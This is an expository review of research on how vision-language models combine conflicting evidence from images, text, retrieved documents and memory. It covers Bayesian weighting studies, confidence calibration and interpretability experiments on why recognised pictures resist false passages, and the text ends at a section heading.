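Psychologists who study perception compare people with an ideal observer, a hypothetical one that combines its senses exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) made the same comparison for VLMs in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*. A typical item contains a photograph of a blue sky, a passage of text that describes the sky as grey, and a question about the sky's colour. They used 2,765 such items, based on scanned documents, everyday photographs and other real-world scenes, to test four small open models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

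To make each source less reliable in steps, the researchers blurred the image at six levels, from none to severe, and replaced between 0% and 100% of the words in the passage with random words from other passages. Combining the two gave 36 versions of every item. For each version, they recorded the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's answer. Blurring the image moved the models towards the text's answer, and replacing words moved them towards the image's. On scanned documents, even mild blur switched Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the text's, probably because it made the small print unreadable.

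Barua and colleagues then tried to predict these results from simpler measurements. They recorded the same log-odds when the model had only the question, which gives its prior preference between the two answers, and when it had the question with either the passage or the image. Subtracting the prior from each of the last two gives the evidence the model gets from that source. Their formula is:

log-odds with both sources = prior + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

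An ideal observer would give the text and the image each a weight of 1, as long as they are independent evidence. A model that weights the text more than the image gives the text more influence than its own reading of the two sources justifies.

To test the formula, they fitted the two weights on items in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the results for items in which both were. The predictions explained 80% to 86% of the variation in log-odds (R-squared) for three of the models and 69% for Gemma3-4B.

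Simpler rules fit worse. Assuming that a model just follows whichever source makes it more confident lowered R-squared by 0.22 to 0.35, and assuming that it adds up the evidence with both weights fixed at 1 lowered it by 0.14 to 0.32. More complicated rules hardly helped. Letting the weight of the text depend on the strength of the image evidence improved R-squared by at most 0.001, and adding a constant and a separate weight for the prior improved it by at most 0.017. So these models seem to blend the two sources with unequal weights.

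Barua and colleagues also made the sources unreliable in other ways, by blacking out parts of the images and rewriting the passages to be vaguer. The old weights predicted the new results about as well as freshly fitted ones.

A model can follow the text even when it gives the image more weight. Qwen3.5-4B did this on the real-world scenes, where its weights were 0.71 for the image and 0.48 for the text. With clean inputs, the text evidence averaged 4.77 in favour of the text's answer, and the image evidence averaged 1.65 against it. Multiplying by the weights gives 2.27 for the text and 1.17 for the image, so the model follows the text. Across all models and datasets, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence, because the passage states its answer outright, while the model has to interpret the image.

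This changes how we should interpret the "blind faith in text" that Deng and colleagues described. A model that follows a false sentence may be favouring text, or it may be getting little information from the picture and a lot from the sentence. Similarly, a model that keeps its identification of bridge A may be giving its own recognition too much weight, or it may have recognised the bridge with high confidence.

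But the formula measures evidence by the model's own probabilities, and neither answer in these items counts as correct, so the test can detect whether a model combines its beliefs badly but not whether those beliefs are wrong. For example, a model that is 90% sure of bridge A but right only 60% of the time could have both weights at exactly 1 and still keep A when it should switch.

Checking a model's weighting against its real accuracy requires questions with known answers. In one experiment in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), six VLMs estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line from an image and a sentence that gave a range. The researchers calculated the ideal weights from each model's errors when it had only the image or only the sentence. All six models gave the image more weight when the ideal weight was higher, but their weight rose only 0.11 to 0.82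 times as fast as the ideal. Part of the reason is that 39% to 78% of the answers were the midpoint of the range in the sentence. A model that gives the image an average weight of 0.3 may therefore be copying the text most of the time and reading the image otherwise.

A model can be accurate on each source separately and still combine them poorly. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) found that GPT-5 Mini made almost no errors from text alone but combined text and images inefficiently.

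### Trust in a source or liking for an answer

In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) ran a similar ideal-observer test on four open models, with short retrieved documents as the text. They used 2,000 questions about objects, colours and positions in photographs. They measured the text evidence by replacing the photograph with a blank grey image, and corrected the weights for measurement error.

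Basavaraj and Chandel also addressed a problem that affects most conflict experiments. If a photograph shows a dog, a document says it is a cat, and the model answers "cat", the model may be following the document or may just tend to say "cat". They therefore matched each item with its reverse, in this case a photograph of a cat with a document that says it is a dog. A model that follows the text will answer "cat" and then "dog", while one that follows the image will answer "dog" and then "cat". A model that gives the same answer both times tends toward that concept whether it appears in the image or the text. The table gives the fitted weights and the percentage of 816 such pairs in each group.

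| Model | Image weight | Text weight | Followed text | Followed image | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 18% | 47% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 41% | 19% | 41% |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 56% | 16% | 28% |

None of the models reached the ideal weight of 1 for either source. The two LLaVA models gave text more weight than images, InternVL3 did the opposite, and Qwen2-VL was nearly balanced. Every model gave the same answer twice in more than a quarter of the pairs, so a one-way test would have made much of this behaviour look like trust in one source. A footbridge test would need the same control. If a model answers "bridge A" for photographs of both A and B, its answer isn't evidence for A, however confident it is.

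Basavaraj and Chandel also measured how often a model that answered correctly with a true document adopted a false claim when the document contained one. They call this rate the Grounding Illusion Score. It ranged from 35% for InternVL3 to 71% for the smaller LLaVA model, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 34% on a subset of 500 items. They conclude that much of the open models' accuracy on clean inputs came from the documents rather than the images.

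That goes too far, because a model can recognise something in an image and still answer from a document that contradicts it. Their own figures suggest that this happened often. InternVL3 answered 93% of questions correctly with a true document, about 73% with no document and 54% with a false one. The false document lowered accuracy by about 19 points because the model abandoned answers it could have got right by itself.

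### Answering again without the documents

Basavaraj and Chandel suggest a simple safeguard that needs no training. The model answers once with the documents and once without them, and if the answers differ, the documents are suspect. They tried several ways of handling such differences. The table shows InternVL3's accuracy with three of these methods, calculated from the changes Basavaraj and Chandel report.

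| If the two answers differ, use | Clear image, false document | Heavily blurred image, true document |
|---|---|---|
| The answer with the document | 54% | 97% |
| The answer from the image alone | 73% | 44% |
| The more confident answer | 65% | 94% |

Going back to the image alone helps when the document is false, but does great damage when the document is true and the image is unreadable. Using the image's answer whenever the two differ is the same as ignoring the document. Model Z follows this policy, whose results depend entirely on how often each case occurs.

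Choosing the more confident answer is safer because it gains 11 points when the document is false and loses only 3 when it is true. But this method relies on the model's confidence. Under difficult conditions, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 16 to 30 points across the four models. An overconfident guess about a footbridge would often be chosen when it shouldn't be.

The model could also decline to answer whenever the two answers differ. Under this rule, InternVL3 answered 62% of the questions with false documents and got 82% of those right. With blurred images and true documents, it answered only 46%, declining many questions it would have gotten right by following the document.

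### Visible colours and remembered names

Barua and colleagues, like Basavaraj and Chandel, tested models by setting an image against text. Anyone could see the answers in the picture, such as a colour, a common object or an invoice number. Naming a footbridge depends on the model's memory as well as sight. Blurring the picture makes the bridge harder to see, but it doesn't reproduce the error a model makes when it sees the bridge clearly and recalls the wrong name.

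The prior in these studies is the answer the model prefers before it has seen the picture or the text, so it isn't the model's recognition of the bridge either. Barua and colleagues measured the prior but didn't vary it independently of the evidence, and they list conflicts with a model's stored knowledge as a case still to test. One result already suggests that the prior might not fit their account. When they gave it its own weight, that weight was close to 1 for three models but only 0.53 to 0.66 for Qwen3.5-4B.

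*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes an experiment in which prior knowledge conflicted with the image, using photographs of objects in the wrong colour, such as a purple banana. The researchers asked the models for the colour of either "the banana" or "the object". Naming the banana made the models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour in the picture. But the researchers' Bayesian prediction failed a calibration check, so they couldn't tell whether the models gave prior knowledge too much weight or too little.

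Kawada and Kellis measured the weight that language models give to their own initial answers in arithmetic problems without images. A Bayesian would give those answers a weight of 1, but the nine models tested gave them between 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.4, odds of 9 to 1 in favor of bridge A would count as only 2.4 to 1. Evidence three times as likely under B would lower the probability of A to 45%, and the model would switch to B when it should have kept A. It is unknown whether VLMs undervalue their recognition of a picture in the same way, since arithmetic errors are very different from misidentifying a bridge.

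## Why does a confident, coherent guess outweigh scattered search results?

Suppose a model identifies the footbridge as A, runs a search that returns several pages about B, and still answers A. Its confidence in A may have been high from the start. A may also fit everything visible in the photograph, while each search result fits only part of it. Or its training may have included few examples that required weighing one source against another.

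Researchers have measured the effect of confidence, mostly in text or with simple drawings. They have also measured how models respond to coherent and incoherent documents, but not whether a model relies more on its own guess when that guess is coherent. The explanation based on training is still a conjecture.

### Surer models follow documents less often

The clearest measurement of confidence comes from text-only language models. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used GPT-4o to write 1,294 questions from web pages about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places. Six models answered first from memory, then again with an excerpt from the page that contained either the right answer or an altered one. The researchers altered numbers by multiplying them by factors from 0.1 to 10, and altered names to varying degrees, from slight changes (Bob Green to Rob Greene) to absurd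 ones (Bob Green to Blob Lawnface).

The researchers could measure confidence in the first answer for models whose token probabilities were available. In all six subjects, the more probable the first answer was, the less often the models adopted the document's answer. The effect was modest. By the fitted slopes, which ran from −0.1 to −0.45, a model that is 90% sure of its first answer is 4 to 18 points less likely to follow the document than one that is 50% sure. The document's plausibility also mattered, since models accepted an altered answer less often the further it was from the truth.

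These models erred mostly by deferring to wrong documents. When GPT-4o was right and the document was wrong, it followed the document 61% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. When the document was right and the model was wrong, each model kept its wrong answer only about 4% of the time. The prompt's instruction to use the retrieved text probably contributed.

Relying on confidence makes sense only if it tracks accuracy. The table compares the two for GPT-4o's answers from memory.

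| Subject | Average token probability | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 84.7% | 44.5% |
| Places | 87.7% | 57.5% |
| Drug doses | 81.8% | 57.8% |
| Dates | 77.3% | 54.0% |
| Olympic records | 49.8% | 62.8% |
| News | 46.9% | 8.8% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy is widest for names. Averaging the token probabilities accounts for part of it, because a name with three tokens at about 85% each is only 61% likely as a whole, but even 61% is well above the 44.5% accuracy. For Olympic records, confidence is lower than accuracy. If confidence alone determined whether GPT-4o kept its answer when a document contradicted it, the model would keep its wrong names more often than its correct records.

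Confidence was still somewhat informative. Wu and colleagues ranked the first answers by probability, ranked the new answers separately, and kept the first answer whenever its percentile was higher. On questions where the model or the document was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also raised the rate at which the model wrongly kept its own answer from 2.1% to 8.5%.

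### Surer of the picture or of the text

When a picture and a text disagree, which one a model follows seems to depend on how sure it is of one compared with the other. In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on six LLaVA and Qwen-VL models by pairing drawings of coloured shapes with sentences that gave a different colour. They made the drawings harder by shrinking the shape in question, partly covering it or adding as many as 70 others. They made the sentences harder by giving the colour indirectly, for example saying that the square shares its colour with a morpho butterfly's wings rather than that it is blue.

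They measured uncertainty as entropy. If a model gives each possible answer token y the probability p(y), the entropy is

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

This is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Each model answered once from the drawing alone and once from the sentence alone, and the researchers compared the two entropies:

relative uncertainty = 2 × (H for text − H for image) / (H for text + H for image)

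An entropy of 0.2 for the sentence and 0.6 for the drawing gives −1, which means that the model is surer of the sentence.

In all six models, the chance of following the sentence fell steadily as the sentence became more uncertain relative to the drawing. But the models differed in their balance point, the relative uncertainty at which they followed each source half the time. The balance point was near or above zero for the LLaVA models but below zero for the Qwen models, so the Qwen models could follow the drawing even when they were somewhat surer of the sentence.

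Zhang and colleagues treat the balance point as a model's inherent preference, which works much like the unequal weights in Barua and colleagues' formula. Qwen2-VL followed the drawings more often than Qwen2.5-VL did, despite its weaker preference for images, because more of the drawings were easy for it. However, the balance points varied considerably between datasets, so they may depend on the material as much as on the model.

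By this account, a model that is very sure of bridge A and gets little from the captions should keep A. The drawings can't show whether keeping A would be right, because a model can see the colour of a square but not the name of a bridge. Low entropy means only that the model strongly favours one answer, and for a bridge that answer can be wrong.

### How far to trust a VLM's confidence

In the WorldVQA result, the most relevant measurement for naming, Gemini 3 Pro's stated confidence was at least 95% on most items, but it named fewer than half correctly. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case on general questions about photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's token probabilities averaged 0.999 over 2,000 answers, but only 55.6% of the answers were right. Part of this gap may come from the measurement, because the probability of a very short answer can approach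 1 whether or not the model is well calibrated.

The same model kept 81% of its identifications in MMKC-Bench but accepted 96% of false birth years. If its confidence was equally uniform there, confidence can't explain why it treated names and dates so differently.

Other multimodal models are less extreme. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) found average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 12 to 24 percentage points, and for most models the gap widened when they reasoned step by step. Yang and Han (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found that a VLM can correct itself repeatedly, arrive at a wrong answer and still report high confidence. In the models they tested, stated confidence depended little on the content of the reasoning, and training meant to improve calibration could make it depend even less.

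Xiao and colleagues reviewed wrong answers given with a confidence above 0.40, a low threshold for calling an answer confident. These errors occurred mainly because the model misperceived a detail in the image or described one that wasn't there.

Misidentification is also common. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave four recent VLMs 1,257 questions that required identifying the subject of a picture and knowing a fact about it. On average, 76.3% of the wrong answers came from misidentifying the subject. When the researchers reworded those questions to name the subject, the models answered 84.9% of them correctly, so they usually knew the fact but had the wrong subject. The exact shares are uncertain because an AI judge sorted the errors.

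A model doesn't always repeat a wrong name, either. The researchers found many pictures that a model named correctly in some of eight tries and wrongly in others. A single answer stated with 95% confidence would hide that variation. None of these studies measured confidence separately for lookalikes such as the two bridges.

### Parts that are no longer there

A strong expectation can override both the picture and a tool's report. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) edited 118 photographs to remove a part that the object normally has, such as an aircraft's horizontal stabiliser. They asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. The models were right 93% to 98% of the time on the original photographs, but their accuracy on the edited ones ranged from 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

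The comparison somewhat overstates the drop, because two of the three options counted as right for the originals and only one for the edited versions. Even so, Qwen 3.5 Flash called the missing part clearly visible in 52% of cases. In one example, a model cropped the image to look for the stabiliser, didn't find it, and concluded that the crop had cut it off.

Guo and colleagues ran one of the few experiments in which the model is wrong and the outside evidence is right. They added a simulated report from an object detector that had failed to find the missing part. When the report came after the model's first answer, Qwen 3.5 Plus improved from 48% to 74%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved only from 44% to 48%, and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 70% to 67%. The researchers interpret these results as a sign that the models are deeply convinced that the part is there.

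However, the simulated report came with low confidence, and a real detector's failure to find something can be weak evidence. At its default setting, the OWLv2 detector found the part in only 47% of the original photographs and reported nothing in 84% of the edited ones. It is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to find nothing when the part is missing as when it is there. A model that gave such a report little weight would be reasonable to do so, and its mistake would be misreading the picture. In the ToolGate experiment, a plain report that an object was absent had a far larger effect on Qwen3-VL-30B, so the wording of a report may matter too.

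Guo and colleagues show that expectations can distort what a model reports seeing. They didn't measure confidence, so their results don't show that more confident models resist the detector more.

### One name that fits every detail

A single name can account for many details at once. Suppose the photograph shows a stone bridge with three arches over a wooded stream, and bridge A matches all of that. Each search result fits only partly, so none accounts for the photograph as well as A does. One page shows similar arches but no stream, and another describes a wooded valley but has no picture.

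This fit is weaker evidence than it appears. If B also has three arches and crosses a wooded stream, those details don't favour A over B, however many there are. They also aren't independent checks, because the model took them all from the same visual tokens in one reading of the picture, so a single misperception can affect several at once.

The guess can also shape the details a model reports. Once the model has written "bridge A", everything it writes afterwards depends partly on those words, so it may describe a blurred mark on the parapet as the date carved on A. Such details can make the model more confident in A, even though they are not independent evidence for it.

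Min and colleagues give an example of a guess that fits the image but is wrong. An aerial photograph shows brick buildings, lawns and a large white domed stadium. In one line of reasoning, a model accurately lists these features, decides they suggest a university in the American Midwest, and answers Northern Iowa. In another, it recognises the stadium as the Carrier Dome and correctly answers Syracuse University.

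They then tested which kind of detail helps. For pictures that a model named correctly only some of the time, they took reasoning that had ended in a wrong name, inserted extra information and let the model continue. The information was either more general description of the picture or a distinctive clue, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting. The table shows how many percentage points each added to accuracy, compared with inserting nothing.

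| Inserted information | Just before the first wrong name | Just after it |
|---|---|---|
| General description | +2.1 | −0.7 |
| Distinctive clue | +13.3 | +7.2 |

Once the model had named the wrong subject, more description didn't help it recover, probably because the description also fit the wrong subject. A distinctive clue did help, but only about half as much as it had before the wrong name appeared. This suggests an early guess makes later evidence less effective.

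The clues were unusually strong evidence, however. A model with access to the answer generated them, and the researchers kept only those that let another model identify the subject without the picture. They found at least one such clue for only 30% of the questions in WorldVQA, and many pictures of footbridges may contain none.

Min and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence, so their experiment doesn't show that a good fit makes a model more confident. Yang and Han's findings count somewhat against that idea, at least for stated confidence, because if the stated number hardly depends on the reasoning, a coherent story in the reasoning can't raise it much. The claim that coherence protects a guess from search results is therefore still an argument rather than an experimental result. To test it, researchers could present the same facts about B either as one consistent page or as scattered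 snippets, and separately vary how many uninformative details of the photograph match A.

### Coherent documents and mixed ones

The coherence of the documents makes a measurable difference, at least in text-only models. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked language models for an answer and a passage supporting it, then produced contrary passages in two ways. Some were the model's own passage with the name swapped, which could yield a text claiming that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. The others were new passages that ChatGPT wrote to support a different answer. Models tended to keep their answers after seeing the swapped text but usually gave them up after seeing the newly written passage.

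The identity conflicts in MMKC-Bench also use swapped names, so models may keep their own answers so often there partly because they resist incoherent text. Xie and colleagues also found that larger models resisted swapped names more than smaller ones in the same family, and Jia and colleagues found the same pattern with pictures.

The results changed when the evidence was mixed. The table shows how often two models kept their original answer on questions about people, places and works, excluding "uncertain" replies.

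| Passages for the model's answer | Passages against it | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9% | 4% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% | 43% |
| 2 | 2 | 75% | 63% |
| 2 | 1 | 91% | 86% |

One supporting passage raised the rate at which GPT-4 kept its original answer from 9% to 50%, even though two other passages still contradicted that answer. When one passage supported the answer and one contradicted it, GPT-4 kept its answer about 80% of the time on questions about the most popular subjects. Xie and colleagues call this tendency confirmation bias.

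That label may be too strong. A supporting passage is a reason to keep an answer, unless the model knows that the passage came from its own memory. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT kept its answer less than half the time, so it showed no preference for memory, although it did with two on each side. The figures also don't measure how often the kept answers were correct. GPT-4 answered only about half of the original questions correctly from memory, so many of the answers it kept may have been wrong.

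For the footbridge, these results suggest that one stray caption reading "bridge A" could make the model much more likely to keep its guess, even if several pages identify the bridge as B.

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) selected questions that language models had answered wrongly from memory, then supplied a real document containing the right answer. Three open models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Llama2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B switched to the right answer about 77% of the time on average, and most of their remaining answers were new mistakes.

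Models kept a wrong answer more often when it also appeared in the document. For example, one model answered from memory that Beyoncé was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The document named Coldplay as the headline act and Beyoncé as a guest, but the model still answered Beyoncé. Across models and datasets, having the wrong answer in the document made models 1 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep it.

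Two further experiments support a causal link. When the researchers added the wrong answer after the document and labelled it as unrelated text, Llama2-7B kept it 4 to 12 points more often. Masking the wrong answer in documents where it already appeared made models keep it up to 1.8 points less often, but usually didn't make them more accurate. Kortukov and colleagues therefore suspect that poor reading causes some of these errors.

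Pages about lookalikes often contain both names. A page that explains how to tell bridge B from bridge A is one of the most useful results a search could return, but a model that guessed A will also find its own answer there.

The low rates of stubbornness in this study depend on favourable conditions. The prompt told the models to take the answer directly from the document, and each document contained it. Search results are usually less tidy. In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to the one that held the answer. Claude Opus then adopted a right answer 78% of the time instead of 90%, mostly because it gave more answers that matched neither its memory nor the document. GPT-4o adopted a false answer 38% of the time instead of 58%, and more often kept its own right answer. The extra documents therefore reduced the influence of both true and false evidence. Of these measurements,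 this one most resembles a page of scattered search results, although it involves no images.

### Practice at weighing sources

Jia and colleagues attribute the preference for internal knowledge to training on isolated pairs of images and captions. They point out that language models, by contrast, learn from long texts that can contain several sources.

One of Jia and colleagues' own results fits this. They describe the InternVL family as trained jointly on images and text from diverse sources, and InternVL3-8B kept far fewer of its identifications than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on multiple-choice questions. But the difference shrank to six points when the models had to write out their answers. The two models also differ in many other ways, and InternVL3 detected far fewer of the conflicts.

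Other results fit the explanation less well. Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted nearly all false birth years, so it can use outside text. Jia and colleagues explain this separately, suggesting that VLMs get more training in perception than in reasoning about facts. The contrast with language models is also doubtful, since Xie and colleagues found that language models resist swapped names too. VLMs also usually build on a language model, so they start with whatever practice that model gained from long texts.

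A simple first check would be to give the same text questions to a VLM and the language model it was built from, along with evidence that conflicts with the answers they would otherwise give. If training on images had weakened the VLM's use of outside evidence, it should do worse than the language model.

A fuller test would train two VLMs from the same language model on the same images and captions. One would see each image-caption pair alone, while the other would also see several pages that sometimes disagreed, with the right answer depending on which page was reliable. Both would then identify obscure bridges using coherent pages, some right and some wrong. If Jia and colleagues are correct, the model trained with the pages should abandon more of its wrong names without abandoning more of its right ones. If it abandoned more of both, it would have learned to defer to documents rather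 than weigh their reliability.

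## What inside the network lets the recognised answer win?

Researchers can test an explanation without the expense of training new models. They take an existing open model, change some of its internal numbers partway through a calculation, and check whether its answer changes. Such experiments have partly explained why models hold on to a remembered fact more firmly when a picture shows its subject than when the prompt names the subject.

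### Layers, attention and MLP blocks

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers (32 in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 48 in Gemma-3-12B). For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer adds to these numbers in two steps. First, attention brings in information from other tokens, using several heads that work in parallel and can each draw on different tokens. Then, for each token, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block adds numbers computed only from that token's own list. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

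Paraselli and colleagues summarise how earlier research explains the way text-only models recall facts. Suppose the question is which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in. As the tokens of the glacier's name pass through the early and middle layers, the MLP blocks at those positions add information about the glacier, including its link to Argentina. In later layers, attention heads at the final token pick out the information needed to answer the question.

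### Turning a picture into a name

If the user supplies a photograph of the glacier instead, no token contains its name. The network first has to identify the glacier from the image tokens and represent it in a form that its MLP blocks can use to add the right facts. If this happens only halfway through the network's layers, the tokens have already passed the early blocks that normally add those facts. Researchers call this the two-hop problem, after the two steps of identification and recall.

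Text-only models have a similar problem with questions that describe a person without naming them. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) tested back-patching, which copies a token's internal representation from a later layer into an earlier one and reruns the model from there. This often produced the right answer, so the model contained the needed knowledge but had identified the person too late to use it.

Cohen and colleagues, who built PopVQA, measured when identification happens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers. They ran the model on two pictures, such as LeBron James and the Spotify logo, then replaced the image tokens' activations at a chosen layer of the first run with those from the second. When they did this at any layer up to 14, the model always named the second subject. After about layer 20, it usually named the first, because the other prompt tokens had already picked up that identity.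 This leaves roughly 12 layers for recalling a fact and producing an answer.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested 14 VLMs on 1,000 factual questions each, asked with a picture or with text alone. They used only pictures whose subject the VLM had identified correctly. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 19% right, compared with 30% for the language model it was built from. The gap was two points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and zero for Gemma-3-12B.

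They then added noise to the tokens for the name or picture and estimated which parts of the network mattered most for the answer. With names, the most important parts were the early layers at the name's position and the middle-to-late layers at the final token. With pictures, three LLaVA models relied only on the later layers at the final token, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B used both sites, as they did for names.

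To test whether the early MLP blocks were the missing part, Venhoff and colleagues took questions that the LLaVA models got wrong but the original language models got right. They copied the language models' early MLP outputs for the name into the LLaVA models. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, while copying them to random positions corrected 16%. The early blocks therefore account for only part of the loss.

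Identifying the subject early also isn't enough for a model to answer as accurately from a picture as from a name. Cohen and colleagues stopped the image tokens from changing between an early layer and layer 20, and checked which subjects the model could still name. In one LLaVA-MORE model, accuracy on these subjects was 18 points lower with pictures than with names, compared with 17 points lower for the other subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity may be present in the image tokens but reach the question's tokens too late to help.

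*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) gives weak support to this idea. In PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, the final token's average attention to each image token stayed low until the last few layers. Most of the study's tests used only 100 to 200 images. Averaging per token can also make the image's influence look small, because each image has 1,024 tokens.

At least one newer model still answers fewer questions when it sees a photograph of the subject than when it is given the name. According to *GraphSeer* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B answered 6% and 11% of the questions on two benchmarks from photographs, and 8% and 14% when the questions named the subject. Some of this gap must come from failing to identify the subject, since the model could name it in only 35% and 47% of the photographs.

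### The same false passage with a name or a picture

Paraselli and colleagues found that six of the seven models they tested gave up facts less easily when a document contradicted them if they had recalled those facts from pictures. We might expect the opposite if models recall facts less well from pictures.

Of their 37,970 pairs, 2,856 are about celebrities, 16,230 about buildings and 18,884 about artworks. Each prompt begins with the false passage. It also includes the subject, as either a name or a picture, a question about the false detail, and an instruction to use both the passage and the model's own knowledge. An answer that matches the model's memory is called parametric, and one that matches the passage is called contextual.

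The researchers kept only the pairs whose subject and fact a model already knew, about 3% to 7% of the total. The table shows the percentage of parametric answers for the three kinds of fact with the largest gaps. In each cell, the first figure is for names and the second is for pictures.

| Model | Artist of a work | Person's occupation | Country of a building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 / 52 | 26 / 61 | 22 / 35 |
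| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 24 / 64 | 43 / 60 | 81 / 83 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 15 / 24 | 14 / 22 | 35 / 56 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26 / 75 | 49 / 77 | 89 / 99 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 37 / 85 | 60 / 75 | 91 / 98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 6 / 37 | 10 / 25 | 2 / 83 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13 / 7 | 12 / 13 | 4 / 3 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost always accepted the false artist when the prompt named the artwork, but kept the right artist about half the time when the prompt showed it. Gemma-3-12B had a larger gap, 81 points, on which country a building is in.

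Birth years showed almost no gap, because the models accepted nearly all the false ones. No model gave the remembered year more than 7% of the time, whether the prompt used a name or a picture. This agrees with the results from MMKC-Bench.

Because the remembered facts were always right, these results show that pictures made models more resistant to false text, not that they made models too stubborn.

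### Finding where the preference arises

Paraselli and colleagues looked for the cause in the smallest model of each family: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-8B. In two of their three main experiments, they measured the log-odds of the two answers:

M = log P(parametric answer) − log P(contextual answer)

A positive M means that the model favours its memory, and a negative M means that it favours the passage.

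They first switched off the MLP blocks at the positions of the name or image tokens, five layers at a time. M moved sharply toward the passage's answer with pictures, but much less with names. The effect with pictures was largest in the early layers of Qwen and Gemma, and in layers 9 to 14 of Ministral. The facts that the MLP blocks add at the image's position therefore help produce the parametric answer, so the preference doesn't arise only at the end of the network, when the model selects its output words. The intervention rarely made the models give an answer that matched neither source, except in Ministral. Excluding those answers didn't change the pattern there.

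One possible reason the same blocks matter so much less for names is that they always add weaker information for names than for pictures. Another is that they add equally strong information for both, but the passage suppresses it when the prompt gives a name.

To find out, the researchers blocked only the attention from the subject's tokens to the passage. With names, M moved strongly toward the remembered answer, so the passage had been suppressing that answer. But the passage could have done this without affecting the MLP blocks, if attention had overwritten the name's own information with the passage's answer.

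They therefore blocked attention again, but kept the MLP outputs at the name's position at their values from the normal run. This removed most of the shift toward memory, so the passage must have been working mainly through the MLP blocks, by reducing the remembered information they added. With pictures, blocking attention changed M only slightly, and restoring the MLP outputs made little further difference, because the passage had hardly suppressed the blocks.

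Paraselli and colleagues suspected that pictures escape this suppression because the network takes too many layers to recognise what they show. They tested this with back-patching, taking the image tokens' numbers from the second half of the network and inserting them at the first layer. The numbers came from a run without the false passage, so they couldn't contain its answer.

Parametric answers fell to near the level for names in all three models. Pictures can therefore trigger the suppression, which rules out the idea that models simply trust anything they recognise in a picture. But the experiment doesn't completely isolate timing, because a back-patched image also goes through many layers twice. In Ministral, patching from about layer 30 onwards also produced more answers that matched neither source, although contextual answers increased too.

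### Is the picture too slow, or just a poor match?

Paraselli and colleagues cite Venhoff and colleagues as evidence that models are slow to work out what a picture shows, but that evidence comes mainly from LLaVA models. Venhoff and colleagues trained simple classifiers (probes) to identify the pictured category from the values inside each layer. The probes did poorly in the early layers of the LLaVA models but well in every layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, two of the three models that Paraselli and colleagues studied in detail.

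The probes only had to distinguish 50 categories from ImageNet, a standard image collection, so they don't show that the models identify a particular painting or bridge so early. Even so, the early MLP blocks in Qwen and Gemma add facts about the pictured subject, which would be difficult if the image tokens contained nothing about its identity. One way to reconcile the results is that the early image tokens identify the subject well enough for the MLP blocks to add facts, but in a different form from its written name. Attention would then be unable to connect the picture with the sentence about it in the passage.

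Another experiment by Paraselli and colleagues supports this interpretation. They replaced the name in the passage with a picture, so that the passage said, for example, that the building pictured was in a particular country. When the question used exactly the same picture, the share of parametric answers fell in all three models and approached the level for names. A close match between the two pictures can explain this drop, but slowness alone can't, because the network presumably takes just as long to process a picture when it appears twice.

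The effect was weaker when the passage had a different picture of the same subject. A retrieved photograph of the footbridge from another angle might therefore do little to help the model connect its caption to the user's photograph. When the question named the subject and the passage showed it only in a picture, the models relied on memory more than when both used the name.

Evidence in image form doesn't always have less influence, though. Lee and colleagues found that nine of their 13 models followed a contradictory passage from ConflictQA somewhat more often when it was shown as an image than as plain text. Such an image still shows the subject's written name, which may be easier to connect with the question than a photograph of the subject.

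### Writing the name before answering

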